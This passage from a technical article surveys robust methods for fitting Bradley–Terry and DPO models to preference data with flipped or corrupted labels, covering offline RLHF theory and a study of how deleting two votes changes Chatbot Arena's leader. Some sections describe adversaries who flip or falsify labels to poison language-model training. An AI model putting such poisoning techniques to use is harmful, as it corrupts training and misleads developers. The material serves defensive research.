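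But smoothing adds to the effect of flips instead of undoing it. Like random flips, it multiplies every margin over one half by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, a clean 90–10 record gives a gap of 1.52 instead of 2.197. If 10 per cent of the labels really flipped, the record is 82–18 and the gap falls to 1.13. More comparisons do not remove this bias, and in an unbalanced design it can change the ranking, as random flips can. The influence is bounded, and a poor choice of ε is less dangerous than with the noise-corrected loss, because for a single pair it changes the size of the gap but never its sign.

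### A likelihood that allows for flips

A third way to use ε is to calculate the probability of the recorded label, flips included, and minimize

−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

This is the Crowd-BT likelihood with reliability 1 − ε. Statisticians call it a redescending loss because its gradient falls towards zero for very surprising outcomes. Chowdhury and colleagues rejected it because its expected value differs from that of the clean loss. But Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that it has the same minimiser as the clean loss if the flip rates are right, which is enough for estimating scores.

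FA-DPO estimates a separate ε for each comparison from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their scores. It alternates between training this flip model and training the language model. As in Crowd-BT, a label with an estimated ε above one half counts as evidence for the opposite preference, and a ranking and its reverse have the same likelihood. FA-DPO therefore needs a good starting point, which a warm-up phase provides. In a test with 20 per cent of labels flipped, accuracy was 97 to 99 per cent with the warm-up and 77 to 85 per cent without it.

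### Trimmed likelihood

An analyst can also discard suspicious comparisons instead of changing how much each one influences the fit. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a trimmed likelihood, which jointly chooses the scores and a subset containing a share 1 − ε of the comparisons to make the subset's likelihood as high as possible. This drops the comparisons that are least likely under the fitted model.

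Trimming works quite well on the 82–18 record, in which 10 per cent of labels had flipped. It removes ten of B's wins, leaving 82–8 and a gap of 2.33, close to the true 2.197. But on clean data, where the record is 90–10, trimming 10 per cent removes all of B's wins, and the gap goes from ln 9 (2.197) to infinity. Trimming 5 per cent leaves 90–5 and a gap of ln 18, or 2.89.

The analyst must know an upper limit on the share of corrupt labels, and the higher that limit, the more the method exaggerates the gaps in clean data. Each comparison's influence is bounded, at either 1 − p or zero. However, if more labels are corrupt than the method trims, some corrupt labels keep their full influence, and the method may first trim the clean labels that contradict them.

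### Density-power losses

In 1998, Ayanendranath Basu and colleagues proposed a general method that weights each observation by the probability the model gives it, raised to a power β. For comparisons, the weight is p^β. Weighting alone would favour expected outcomes and so exaggerate the gaps, as trimming does. The method therefore subtracts the average weighted pull that the model itself predicts. For the Bradley–Terry model, the pull becomes

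(1 − p)[p^β(1 − p) + p(1 − p)^β].

At β = 0 the bracket equals 1, which gives the ordinary pull. For any positive β, the pull approaches zero as p approaches zero, so the loss is redescending. The analyst has to choose β but doesn't need to know the flip rate.

Swapping p and 1 − p does not change the expression in the bracket, so true and false labels on the same pair get the same weight. The method downweights whole pairs according to how lopsided they are. For a single pair, it always fits the recorded odds and so does not correct for flips. A clean 90–10 record gives ln 9 ≈ 2.20, but if flips turn that record into 82–18, the method gives 1.52.

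The method resists flipped labels in one pair by relying more on the other pairs. Suppose A beats B nine times in ten and B beats C nine times in ten, so the model implies that A beats C 81 times in 82. Raters compare each pair equally often, and 10 per cent of the labels between A and C are flipped. Ordinary maximum likelihood then estimates A's lead over B as 1.59, when the true value is 2.197. With β = 1, the estimate is 2.04, because the lopsided A–C pair gets little weight. On clean data, the method is accurate with enough comparisons but slightly less efficient than maximum likelihood. In this example, it needs about 8 per cent more comparisons to estimate A's lead over B with the same precision.

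At β = 1 the loss is equivalent to squared error, the squared difference between the outcome (0 or 1) and its predicted probability. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* lists squared error among the robust alternatives to the log-likelihood. But redescending losses may have several local minima. If the starting scores are badly wrong, true labels can seem so unlikely under the model that they have almost no effect on the fit.

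Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, adapted the idea to language models. They prove that DPO, cDPO and the noise-corrected loss are not redescending and offer Hölder-DPO as a replacement. To make it practical, they approximate the subtracted term by an average over the data. This makes the pull proportional to p^γ(1 − p)², where γ plays the role of β. At γ = 1 this is again squared error. At their default, γ = 2, the pull is the same for an outcome and its reverse, so the response with more labels in its favour always wins, and a 51–49 pair gets an infinite gap just as a clean 90–10 pair does. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is coarse.

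### A sparse outlier term for each comparison

Bukharin and colleagues gave every comparison its own error term δ, as Huber-LASSO did for video ratings. Their method, R3M, sets the probability of the recorded outcome to σ(u + δ) and minimizes

Σ [−ln σ(u + δ) + λ|δ|], with λ between 0 and 1.

With the scores fixed, the best δ is

max{ln(1/λ − 1) − u, 0}.

If the fitted probability p is at least 1 − λ, δ is zero. Otherwise, δ raises the probability to exactly 1 − λ. The pull is therefore the smaller of 1 − p and λ. The formula for δ is quick to calculate, so R3M takes hardly longer to train than the ordinary model.

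The analyst must choose λ but doesn't need to know the flip rate. On clean data the cap widens the gaps, because it reduces the influence of upsets more than that of expected results. This distortion can be large but is always finite. For any λ up to 0.9, a 90–10 pair gets a gap of ln(9/λ − 1), which is 2.83 at λ = 0.5 and 4.49 at λ = 0.1.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the score gaps is at most of the order (s + d)/n, where s is the number of outliers, d the number of scores and n the number of comparisons. If s is no larger than d, this matches the rate for clean data. But the proof sets the penalty so high that the cap on the pull is 1, and no comparison's pull reaches that cap. Every δ is therefore zero, and R3M reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem shows that a few outliers of limited size do little harm to the ordinary fit, but not that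 R3M can find them.

The table compares the losses at typical settings, with both density-power losses rescaled to have the ordinary pull at p = ½. The middle column gives the pull of a recorded outcome to which the model assigns probability 0.01.

| Loss | Pull at p = 0.01 | Gap fitted to a clean 90–10 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.99 | 2.20 |
| Noise-corrected, ε = 0.05 | 1.05 | 2.83 |
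| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 0.94 | 1.82 |
| Likelihood with flips, ε = 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.83 |
| Trimmed by 5% | 0 if trimmed | 2.89 |
| Density power, β = 1 | 0.04 | 2.20 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.001 | Infinite |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.83 |

### Tests with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a language model to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment-rating model supplied the true reward, and they kept only pairs of reviews with a clear difference in sentiment. They then flipped each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO, which adds label smoothing, and 0.99 for the noise-corrected loss, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the reward was 0.78 for the ordinary loss, 0.87 for label smoothing and 0.94 for the noise-corrected loss. Label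 smoothing therefore lowered the reward in DPO but raised it when a separate reward model was used.

Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the film-review test with Hölder-DPO, using the same language model and sentiment rater but training for longer. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO's average reward was 0.94, the highest of the methods they tried. Those methods included the noise-corrected loss, for which Chowdhury and colleagues had reported 0.99 at the same flip rate. Training details evidently affect which method looks best.

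Hölder-DPO also did best on OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, with 40 per cent of labels flipped. GPT-4 preferred its responses to the reference responses 63 per cent of the time with an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 58 per cent for DPO and 57 per cent for the noise-corrected loss. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65, 60 and 60 per cent.

The film reviews are an easy test for Hölder-DPO because the better review always won before the researchers flipped any labels, so every upset was an error. A loss that pushes a pair with a 90–10 split to an infinite gap does no harm when no honest pair splits that way. The simulated tests of Huber-LASSO had the same weakness, because their honest raters never disagreed.

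### Tests with flips that depend on the responses

Xu and colleagues made label flips depend on response length, since long texts are harder to judge. They removed pairs with close ratings from UltraFeedback, trained a one-billion-parameter language model on the rest, and measured its accuracy on clean test pairs.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | Noise-corrected | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
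| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The noise-corrected loss was better than DPO up to 30 per cent flips but worse at 40 per cent, where it did no better than guessing. Its proof assumes that flips are equally likely on every pair, which was not the case here. FA-DPO's performance barely dropped, but the test favoured it because a logistic model generated the flips and FA-DPO fitted a logistic model that used response length. Flips that depend on something its model leaves out, such as a rater's dislike of a topic, would be a harder test.

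Bukharin and colleagues tested three kinds of rater error in simulated robot tasks. In the first, raters chose at random more often when two movements were similar in quality. This is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with smaller score gaps, so it contains no corruption. In the second, raters gave too much weight to the end of each recording, and in the third they misjudged the clearest pairs. R3M did better than the ordinary loss in nearly every setting, though the results varied widely between runs. Both methods did poorly when the errors were on the clearest 25 per cent of pairs, where performance across the three robot tasks was 8 to 21 per cent of normal with the ordinary loss and 16 to 26 per cent with R3M.

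They also trained Llama-2 7B on real preference data without added flips. The language model Claude 3 compared the trained models' responses to 800 test prompts with those of the model before preference training. On HH-RLHF, R3M won 64.1 per cent of the comparisons and DPO 59.9 per cent. On a set of summaries of Reddit posts, R3M won 62.1 per cent and DPO 57.7 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so R3M's advantage over DPO is likely but not certain. A simpler method trains once, drops the pairs whose fitted gap is below a threshold, and trains again. It did about as well on the summaries, with 62.6 per cent, but took twice as much computation.

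### How many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong

Several of these methods yield widely different estimates of the share of bad labels in HH-RLHF. R3M gave a nonzero δ to 1.2 per cent of the comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues got the best accuracy with ε = 0.1, the lowest value they tried. Hölder-DPO put the share at about 25 per cent.

Hölder-DPO estimates the share of bad labels by scaling the model's probabilities by a constant, finding the value that fits best, and subtracting it from 1. This assumes that the true model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. In the film-review test with 40 per cent flips, the estimate was 24 per cent at the default γ = 2 and 44 per cent at γ = 8. The method's ranking of individual labels was more reliable. At γ = 2, 93 per cent of the labels it flagged were flipped.

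Fujisawa and colleagues then removed the flagged labels from HH-RLHF and trained on the rest. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the full data, so the flagged labels had harmed training. In many of the flagged pairs, both responses answered a prompt that a chatbot should refuse. Neither response was acceptable, so it makes sense to remove these pairs but not to reverse their labels.

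Wu quotes an agreement rate of about 63 per cent between HH-RLHF's annotators and Anthropic's researchers, and infers that 10 to 15 per cent of labels are wrong. That estimate depends on what one assumes about honest raters. If every pair had a right answer and both groups erred independently at the same rate, 63 per cent agreement would mean that each group erred 24.5 per cent of the time. But if honest opinion on a typical pair splits about 75 to 25, two raters would agree about as often even with no flipped labels.

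## Learning a policy offline from corrupted preference data

Developers usually build a reward model to train a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A trajectory records the states reached and the actions taken in one run of a policy. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues start from a fixed set of N pairs of trajectories, each labeled with the one a rater preferred. They look for a policy close to the best one even though part of the data is corrupt. Because the learner works offline, it cannot repeat a comparison that looks wrong, as a dueling bandit can.

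The attacker sees all the data and then changes up to a fraction ε of the pairs. It may flip labels or falsify trajectories. Mandal and colleagues call this Huber contamination, but it fits the definition of strong contamination because the attacker sees the sample before acting.

Each trajectory lasts H steps. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, with unknown weights θ. The trajectory's total reward is its score in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of moving to each next state is also linear in the features. A policy's suboptimality gap is the best policy's expected total reward minus its own. A chatbot that answers single prompts is the case H = 1, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

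### Coverage and pessimism

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, B or C. Raters have compared A with B 1,000 times, and A won 600. They have compared A with C only ten times, and A won eight. An attacker can flip seven labels, or 0.7 per cent of the data. If the attacker flips seven of A's wins over B, A's estimated lead in log-odds falls from 0.405 to 0.376, and A still ranks above B. Flipping seven of A's wins over C instead puts C ahead of A by nine wins to one, a lead of 2.197. A learner that trusts the fitted reward then sends the robot along C every time, although C is the worst route.

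Data cover a policy well if they contain enough comparisons relevant to its behaviour. Poor coverage is dangerous because a learner searches for the highest estimated reward, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where data are sparse. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies ensuring sufficient conservatism as a primary challenge of offline learning, even when the data are uncorrupted.

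The usual remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the least favourable reward that the data allow. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the analyst measures each policy against a reference, here route B. If the analyst knows that at most seven labels are false, and sampling error is ignored, A's lead over B is at least 0.376. C may be 0.98 worse than B, because undoing seven flips would restore A's eight wins over C, so the pessimistic choice is A. The analyst would also reject C if the nine-to-one record were uncorrupted and C really were the best route. Pessimism therefore guarantees only a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover.

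The theorems use two measures of coverage. Let x be the difference between the features of the two trajectories in a pair, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over uncorrupted pairs. Uniform coverage requires every eigenvalue of Σ to be at least ξ, up to a scale factor, so that the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. If each item has its own feature, the smallest eigenvalue, ignoring the direction that shifts all scores equally, is the comparison graph's algebraic connectivity divided by the number of comparisons.

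The relative condition number α asks only about the policy that the analyst wants to match. It is the largest value, over all vectors w, of

wᵀΣ′w / wᵀΣw,

where Σ′ is the same average for pairs that set the target policy against the reference. In the robot example, α is the effective resistance between the chosen route and B when each pair's conductance is its share of the data. It is about 1 for a policy that takes A and 102 for one that takes C.

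### Fitting the reward

Under uniform coverage, the method of Mandal and colleagues works as follows:

1. It splits the data at random into three parts.
2. It estimates Σ from the first part with a technique that tolerates corrupt entries. It uses the estimate to rescale the feature differences in the second part, and removes pairs whose features look too extreme.
3. It fits θ to the remaining pairs by trimmed likelihood. The algorithm starts at θ = 0 and alternates between choosing which pairs to keep and refitting, until a round improves the likelihood by less than ε².
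4. It hands the fitted reward and the third part of the data to a corruption-robust learning algorithm, which returns a policy.

This version needs no pessimism, because the data determine the reward reasonably well in every direction. But uniform coverage becomes hard to satisfy as the number of features, d, grows. In a one-step problem with feature vectors of length at most 1, the eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most 4, so ξ cannot exceed 4/d. The theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5ε, so the corruption fraction ε can be at most 0.8/d, or 0.08 per cent with 1,000 features.

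With weaker coverage, the method keeps a whole confidence set of rewards. The set contains every θ of limited size whose average log-likelihood is within

6εH√d + (2d/N) log(HN/δ)

of the fitted one's, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The second term allows for sampling error and shrinks as N grows. The first allows for corruption and does not. It contains H√d because a single false label can change the log-likelihood by about as much as the largest possible reward gap.

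These constants are very conservative. Suppose a one-step problem has ten features, ε = 0.01 and unlimited data, and the favourite in every pair wins 60 per cent of the time. The set still includes rewards under which the favourite wins only about 30 per cent of the time, which reverses every preference. Direct counting shows that flipping 1 per cent of all labels could not reverse them all.

### What the corruption-robust oracle returns

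The learner now wants the policy that maximizes the worst-case advantage over the reference across the confidence set. Mandal and colleagues search over rewards instead of policies. They look for the θ in that set for which the best policy's advantage over the reference is smallest, then return a policy that is nearly optimal for that θ. The search is feasible because the best achievable value is a convex function of θ in this linear model, so an algorithm can descend towards the minimum without getting stuck in a worse local minimum.

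To evaluate a candidate θ, the method calls an oracle, a subroutine that the proof treats as a black box. The oracle takes a reward and the corrupted trajectories and returns a nearly optimal policy for that reward. It has to be robust to corruption because the trajectories also show where each action leads, and the attacker may have falsified that information too.

A zero-order oracle returns only a policy and its estimated value, so the method must estimate the slope by changing θ slightly in random directions and measuring the change in value. If each estimated value may be wrong by f, dividing by a step of size μ gives an error of about f/μ in the slope. A larger step reduces this error but blurs the slope by an amount of order μ. The best choice is μ = √f, which leaves an error of order √f. The method uses an existing oracle, R-LSVI, for which f is of order √ε under this coverage condition,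 so the final error is of order ε^(1/4).

A first-order oracle also returns the slope, which avoids this loss. A policy's value is θ multiplied by the average features it encounters, so those average features are the slope. Mandal and colleagues build such an oracle by using robust averages at each step. The oracle needs an additional coverage condition, with a constant ν, on the target policy's average features.

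### The guarantees, and the error that remains

Each bound combines a sampling error, which vanishes as N grows, with a term that depends on ε and remains however large N is. The bound on the sampling error falls as 1/√N under uniform coverage, but only as 1/N^(1/4) in the other two cases. The table gives the term in ε, where the constant κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the possible win probabilities. The last column shows the factor in ε alone, with δ = 0.05.

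| Coverage | Oracle | Error left with unlimited data, up to constants and logarithms | Factor at ε = 1% and 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (ξ) | Zero-order, one call | (H³ + √(Hd)) exp(2L) ε^(1−o(1)) / ξ | 0.14 and 0.003 |
| Relative condition number (α) | Zero-order, many calls | H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4) | 0.32 and 0.1 |
| Both α and ν bounded | First-order | νκH²d^(3/2)√ε | 0.1 and 0.01 |

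The expression ε^(1−o(1)) stands for ε times exp(√ln(1/(2δε))). It is nearly linear in ε only when ε is tiny, and at 1 per cent corruption it is larger than √ε. With ten features, one step and ε = 0.01, the method in the second row also needs about 100 billion comparisons and as many calls to the oracle, ignoring constant factors.

L is the greatest length of a trajectory's feature vector and can be as large as √H. For trajectories of H = 25 steps, exp(2L) can therefore reach about 22,000. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) finds that the original proof for uniform coverage wrongly omitted a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. A factor like this is to be expected, because the labels on a lopsided pair reveal little about the size of the reward gap. If corruption lowers a win rate from 50 to 49 per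 cent, the log-odds change by 0.04, but a drop from 99 to 98 per cent changes them by 0.70.

No method can eliminate the dependence on ε. Suppose all the data compare two actions, each wins half of the recorded comparisons, and 1 per cent of labels may be false. The first action's true win probability may be 51 or 49 per cent, so its reward may be 0.04 higher or lower than the other's. Any policy, even a random one, loses at least 0.02 on average in one of the two cases. If only a tenth of the data compare these actions, the attacker can concentrate its flips there. The true win probability may then be 60 or 40 per cent, and the unavoidable loss rises to 0.20. This is why the first bound divides ε by ξ. In the cut problem that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the error could vanish because the adversary could not corrupt most pairs.

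The weaker guarantees depend on √ε because the likelihood is almost flat near its maximum. A shift of size t in the reward lowers the likelihood only by an amount of order t², so a confidence set that allows a drop of order ε must include shifts of order √ε. Nearly linear dependence on ε is optimal under uniform coverage, but nobody has shown whether √ε is the best possible without uniform coverage.

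Zhou, Wu and Orabona get better rates for one-step problems in which the attacker can change only labels. Apart from the exponential factor, their rates are ε/ξ under uniform coverage and √ε under a bounded relative condition number. Their loss corrects for random flips that a data collector may add to protect raters' privacy. Without those flips, it is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with a limit on the size of θ, so the guarantee requires no trimming. If feature differences have length at most 1, flipping εN labels changes the average gradient by at most ε, and dividing by the smallest curvature bounds the change in θ. In theory, therefore, trimming and filtering are mainly useful against falsified trajectories.

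Randomly flipping labels to protect privacy can also help an attacker. If the collector flips each label with probability f, correcting for the flips multiplies the labels' effect by 1/(1 − 2f). In the bounds, the harm from an attacker who acts after the flips grows by the same factor, which is 2 when f = 1/4. An attacker who acts before the flips gains nothing from them, because they dilute the false labels as much as the true ones.

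### Several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to n agents that affect one another, such as autonomous vehicles. Each pair of trajectories has n labels, one for each agent's preference. The agents' preferences may differ, so there may be no joint policy that is best for all of them. The target is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap is the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

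Learning an equilibrium offline requires data that cover both the equilibrium and every change that one agent could make while the others keep to their policies, a condition known as unilateral coverage. If two vehicles in the records always take turns at a narrow bridge, nobody can tell what either would gain by pushing ahead, or whether taking turns is an equilibrium.

The method fits each agent's reward by trimmed likelihood. For every joint policy, it then takes a high estimate of what each agent could get by deviating, subtracts a low estimate of what the agent gets under that policy, and sums the differences over agents. It picks the policy with the smallest sum. The remaining Nash gap is of order nε^(1−o(1)) under uniform coverage and n√ε under unilateral coverage. These are the single-agent rates multiplied by n, as expected for a sum over agents.

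Under unilateral coverage, the method must also search for the least favourable reward, but the gradient of the Nash gap with respect to θ is not observable. In place of this gradient, Nika and colleagues use a robust estimate of the average feature difference between the two policies that generated the data. The estimate is biased, but they prove that the bias is small enough to keep the √ε rate.

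Checking every joint policy is infeasible, so Nika and colleagues also give an algorithm for a less demanding target, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and none gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. The algorithm keeps the √ε rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. They have not tested any of these algorithms experimentally.

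### From linear models to language models

Training a language model is simpler than the general problem in one respect, because adding a word to a text has a known result that the learner does not have to infer from corrupted data. In other respects, the theory is far from practice. A neural network learns its own features, so false labels can change the features as well as their weights. The best achievable value may not be convex in the network's parameters, in which case the guarantee for the least favourable reward search no longer holds. The analyst must also supply an upper limit on ε. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in preliminary simulations of a large grid world, and they name language-model training as an open challenge.

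Direct preference optimization (DPO) also lacks the pessimistic step. In Zhou, Wu and Orabona's analysis, a pessimistic learner needs data that cover one good policy, whereas DPO needs data that cover every policy it could choose. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds pessimism to a method of this kind and drops the assumption of linearity. Let u be the ratio of a response's new probability to its probability before training. DPO scores the response by a multiple of ln u, and SquareχPO by the same multiple of u + ln u. An inflated reward therefore changes the policy much less under SquareχPO. To give a response a lead of ten units over one whose probability has not changed, DPO has to make it about 22,000 times as likely as before training, and SquareχPO only 8.8 times.

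SquareχPO also replaces the log loss with squared error, which limits the loss from any one label. Under Huber contamination of the labels, its suboptimality gap is at most of the order

exp(2R) · (V/R) · √C · (√(log|Π|/n) + √ε),

where R is the largest reward, V ≥ R limits the reward gaps that the policies can express, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n the number of comparisons. C is the average of u under the target policy. It is 100 if the target always gives responses that the original model gave 1 per cent of the time. The exponential factor makes the bound weak for large rewards. With R = 4, a constant of 1 and the most favourable values of V and C, the bound is below the largest possible loss only if fewer than two labels in a million are corrupt.

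*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) combines a pessimistic objective with a separate error term for each comparison, a technique that Bukharin and colleagues used in R3M. It also corrects for reward models' tendency to give long responses higher scores.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defends DPO against an attacker who flips up to K labels of their choice. It assumes a policy with fixed features, for which flipping a pair's label changes the gradient by a multiple of that pair's vector x, regardless of the current parameters. The length of x can therefore be used before training to measure how much harm a flip could do. The paper's method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the longest x, whether or not their labels look suspicious.

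They prove a limit on how far the attacked gradient can be from the clean one. If s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the possible effects of flipping each pair, the limit is

(K·s_{K+1} + s₁ + … + s_K)/N + K·s_{K+1}/(N − K).

For ordinary DPO without trimming, the limit is (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, which is never larger than the limit for Trim-K. The Trim-K formula includes the harm from deleting honest data as well as the effect of the flips that survive, so it does not show that trimming helps, and the evidence for Trim-K comes from the experiments.

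Yang, Xu and Lai used 160,000 preferences between Reddit replies, represented each reply by 384 fixed features, and flipped 30 per cent of the labels. They measured the divergence between each trained policy's probabilities and those of a policy trained on clean data. When the attack flipped the pairs with the largest possible effect, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the most favourable case for Trim-K, because the attack flips the pairs that the method deletes. In a test against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, they also penalized changes from the starting policy, and trimming lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118.

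In further tests on three data sets, the penalized versions did better than ordinary DPO when 20 to 30 per cent of labels were flipped. With fewer flips, the information lost through trimming and the penalty sometimes did more harm than the attack. Yang, Xu and Lai have tried the method beyond fixed features only on small nonlinear policies.

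## How two votes changed the top of a Chatbot Arena ranking

Trimming deletes comparisons to improve an estimate. Deleting comparisons can also test whether the top place in a finished ranking depends on a few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues ran this test on Chatbot Arena in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. In a public set of 57,477 votes on 64 models, the researchers found that deleting two particular votes changes which model ranks first. This can happen even if both votes are sincere and nobody is attacking the site.

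### Searching for the most influential votes

A ranking is top-k robust at level α if no deletion of up to a fraction α of the votes changes which k models score highest. There are too many possible deletions to try them all. With α at 0.1 per cent, there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes to delete, according to MIT News, in *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. Even trying every pair of votes would mean refitting the ranking model 1.65 billion times.

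The top k can change only if some model inside it falls below some model outside it. Huang and colleagues therefore check such pairs one at a time, starting with the closest:

1. They fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. For a model i in the top k and a model j outside it, they estimate the influence of every vote on the gap θᵢ − θⱼ, including votes that involve neither model.
3. They select the votes whose deletion would narrow the gap most, up to a fraction α of the total, and add up their influences.
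4. If the sum predicts a reversal, they delete those votes, refit the model exactly and check the order.
5. They stop at the first confirmed reversal, and otherwise go on to the next pair.

This shortcut is the approximate maximum influence perturbation, which Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* to check findings in economics. To a first approximation, the influences of individual votes add up. The most damaging set of a given size therefore consists of the votes with the largest individual influences, which can be found by sorting the votes instead of searching over subsets. Testing the top one and top five on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

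The refit makes a reported reversal certain, because anyone can delete the listed votes and see the new order. An error in the approximation could only make the check overlook a smaller set. (The influence formula printed in the paper does seem to contain a superfluous factor of p(1 − p).)

A ranking may not be robust even if the check finds no reversal. Suppose a new model has won 30 of its 32 votes, all against one opponent. Its score is then 2.71 above the opponent's, while the leader's is 5 above. The influence formula predicts that deleting either of the new model's two losses would raise its score by 0.5, and deleting both by 1.0. That is well short of the 2.29 it needs to catch the leader, so a check limited to two deletions would not recompute the scores. But deleting both would leave the new model with no losses and an infinite score, so the check would miss the reversal. Statisticians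 use the term masking for cases like this, in which several observations have a large effect together although none looks important alone.

### How many deletions each ranking withstood

The table gives the smallest deletions Huang and colleagues found that change first place. People cast the votes unless the table names AI judges. Vision Arena is a website like Chatbot Arena for questions about images, and Search Arena is one for models that search the web. The basketball data cover 50 NBA teams, and the tennis data cover ten leading male players from 2020 to 2024.

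| Data | Votes or games | Deletions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.0035% |
| Basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

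The human ranking was easier to overturn than the AI judges' ranking on Chatbot Arena, but harder on MT-Bench. The Chatbot Arena result was reversed in an earlier version of the analysis that discarded tied votes. In that version, it took nine deletions to change the human ranking and four to change the AI judges' ranking.

Changing the top three in the Chatbot Arena ranking required deleting 29 votes, but changing the top ten required deleting only one, a vote for Gemini Pro over Mixtral-8x7B.

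Measuring deleted votes as a share of all votes makes a leaderboard with many models look more fragile than one with few. In every reversal that Huang and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena, each deleted vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places. The average model there took part in about 1,800 votes, so two deletions are about 0.1 per cent of its votes. On MT-Bench, a single model can take part in 30 per cent of the votes, or about 1,000, so 92 deletions are about 9 per cent of its votes. Measured this way, MT-Bench is about 80 times as robust as Chatbot Arena, whereas the table suggests almost 800 times.

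Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to MT-Bench's expert raters and carefully written questions, but they did not test this explanation. The top model on MT-Bench also had a wider lead. In the analysis without ties, it won 63 per cent of its direct contests with the runner-up, compared with 55 per cent for the top model on Chatbot Arena.

### The two votes

One of the two voters asked how to package Python classes so that people could install them with a standard tool. GPT-4-0125-preview gave a complete step-by-step guide, but the voter chose Vicuna-13b, a much smaller model whose shorter answer broke off mid-sentence. The other voter, a computer science student, wanted challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4-0125-preview suggested ten, including a memory allocator and a compiler. The student preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th and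 mostly proposed AI applications with no particular connection to C++.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it picked GPT-4-0125-preview's both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

Like the tennis upsets in Xu and colleagues' search for outliers, these votes are not necessarily mistakes. Some upsets occur even when everyone votes carefully, and the check tends to select them because they have the largest residuals.

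GPT-4-1106-preview must have led at first, and deleting the two votes must have put GPT-4-0125-preview ahead. The appendix to the paper by Huang and colleagues reproduces both votes, and both are losses for GPT-4-0125-preview. Deleting a model's losses can only raise its score relative to every other model's, so the deletion could not have moved GPT-4-0125-preview out of first place. In another passage of the appendix, Huang and colleagues assume that GPT-4-1106-preview led at first, but in several places they write the reverse, and The Decoder repeats this error in *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

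### Should near-ties flip?

The two leaders were successive previews of the same product, and nearly equal models can reasonably be expected to change places easily. Random deletions support this expectation. In each of 100 trials, Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1 per cent of the Chatbot Arena votes, and the leader changed in 23 of them. When they deleted 0.1 per cent, the leader changed in 3 per cent of trials. In the other eight data sets, deleting 1 per cent at random never changed the leader.

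Deleting a random 1 per cent of the data typically moves an estimate by a tenth of its standard error. Because these deletions changed the leader in 23 per cent of trials, the lead must have been only roughly 0.07 standard errors. With a fresh set of votes of the same size, the runner-up would have come first almost half the time.

Broderick and colleagues explain more generally how worst-case deletion relates to sampling error. Let Δ be the gap between two scores, and let σ, the noise, be the gap's standard error multiplied by √N, where N is the number of votes. To a first approximation, deleting a fraction α of the votes can close the gap if

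Δ/σ ≤ T, where T is the sum of the deleted votes' influences divided by σ.

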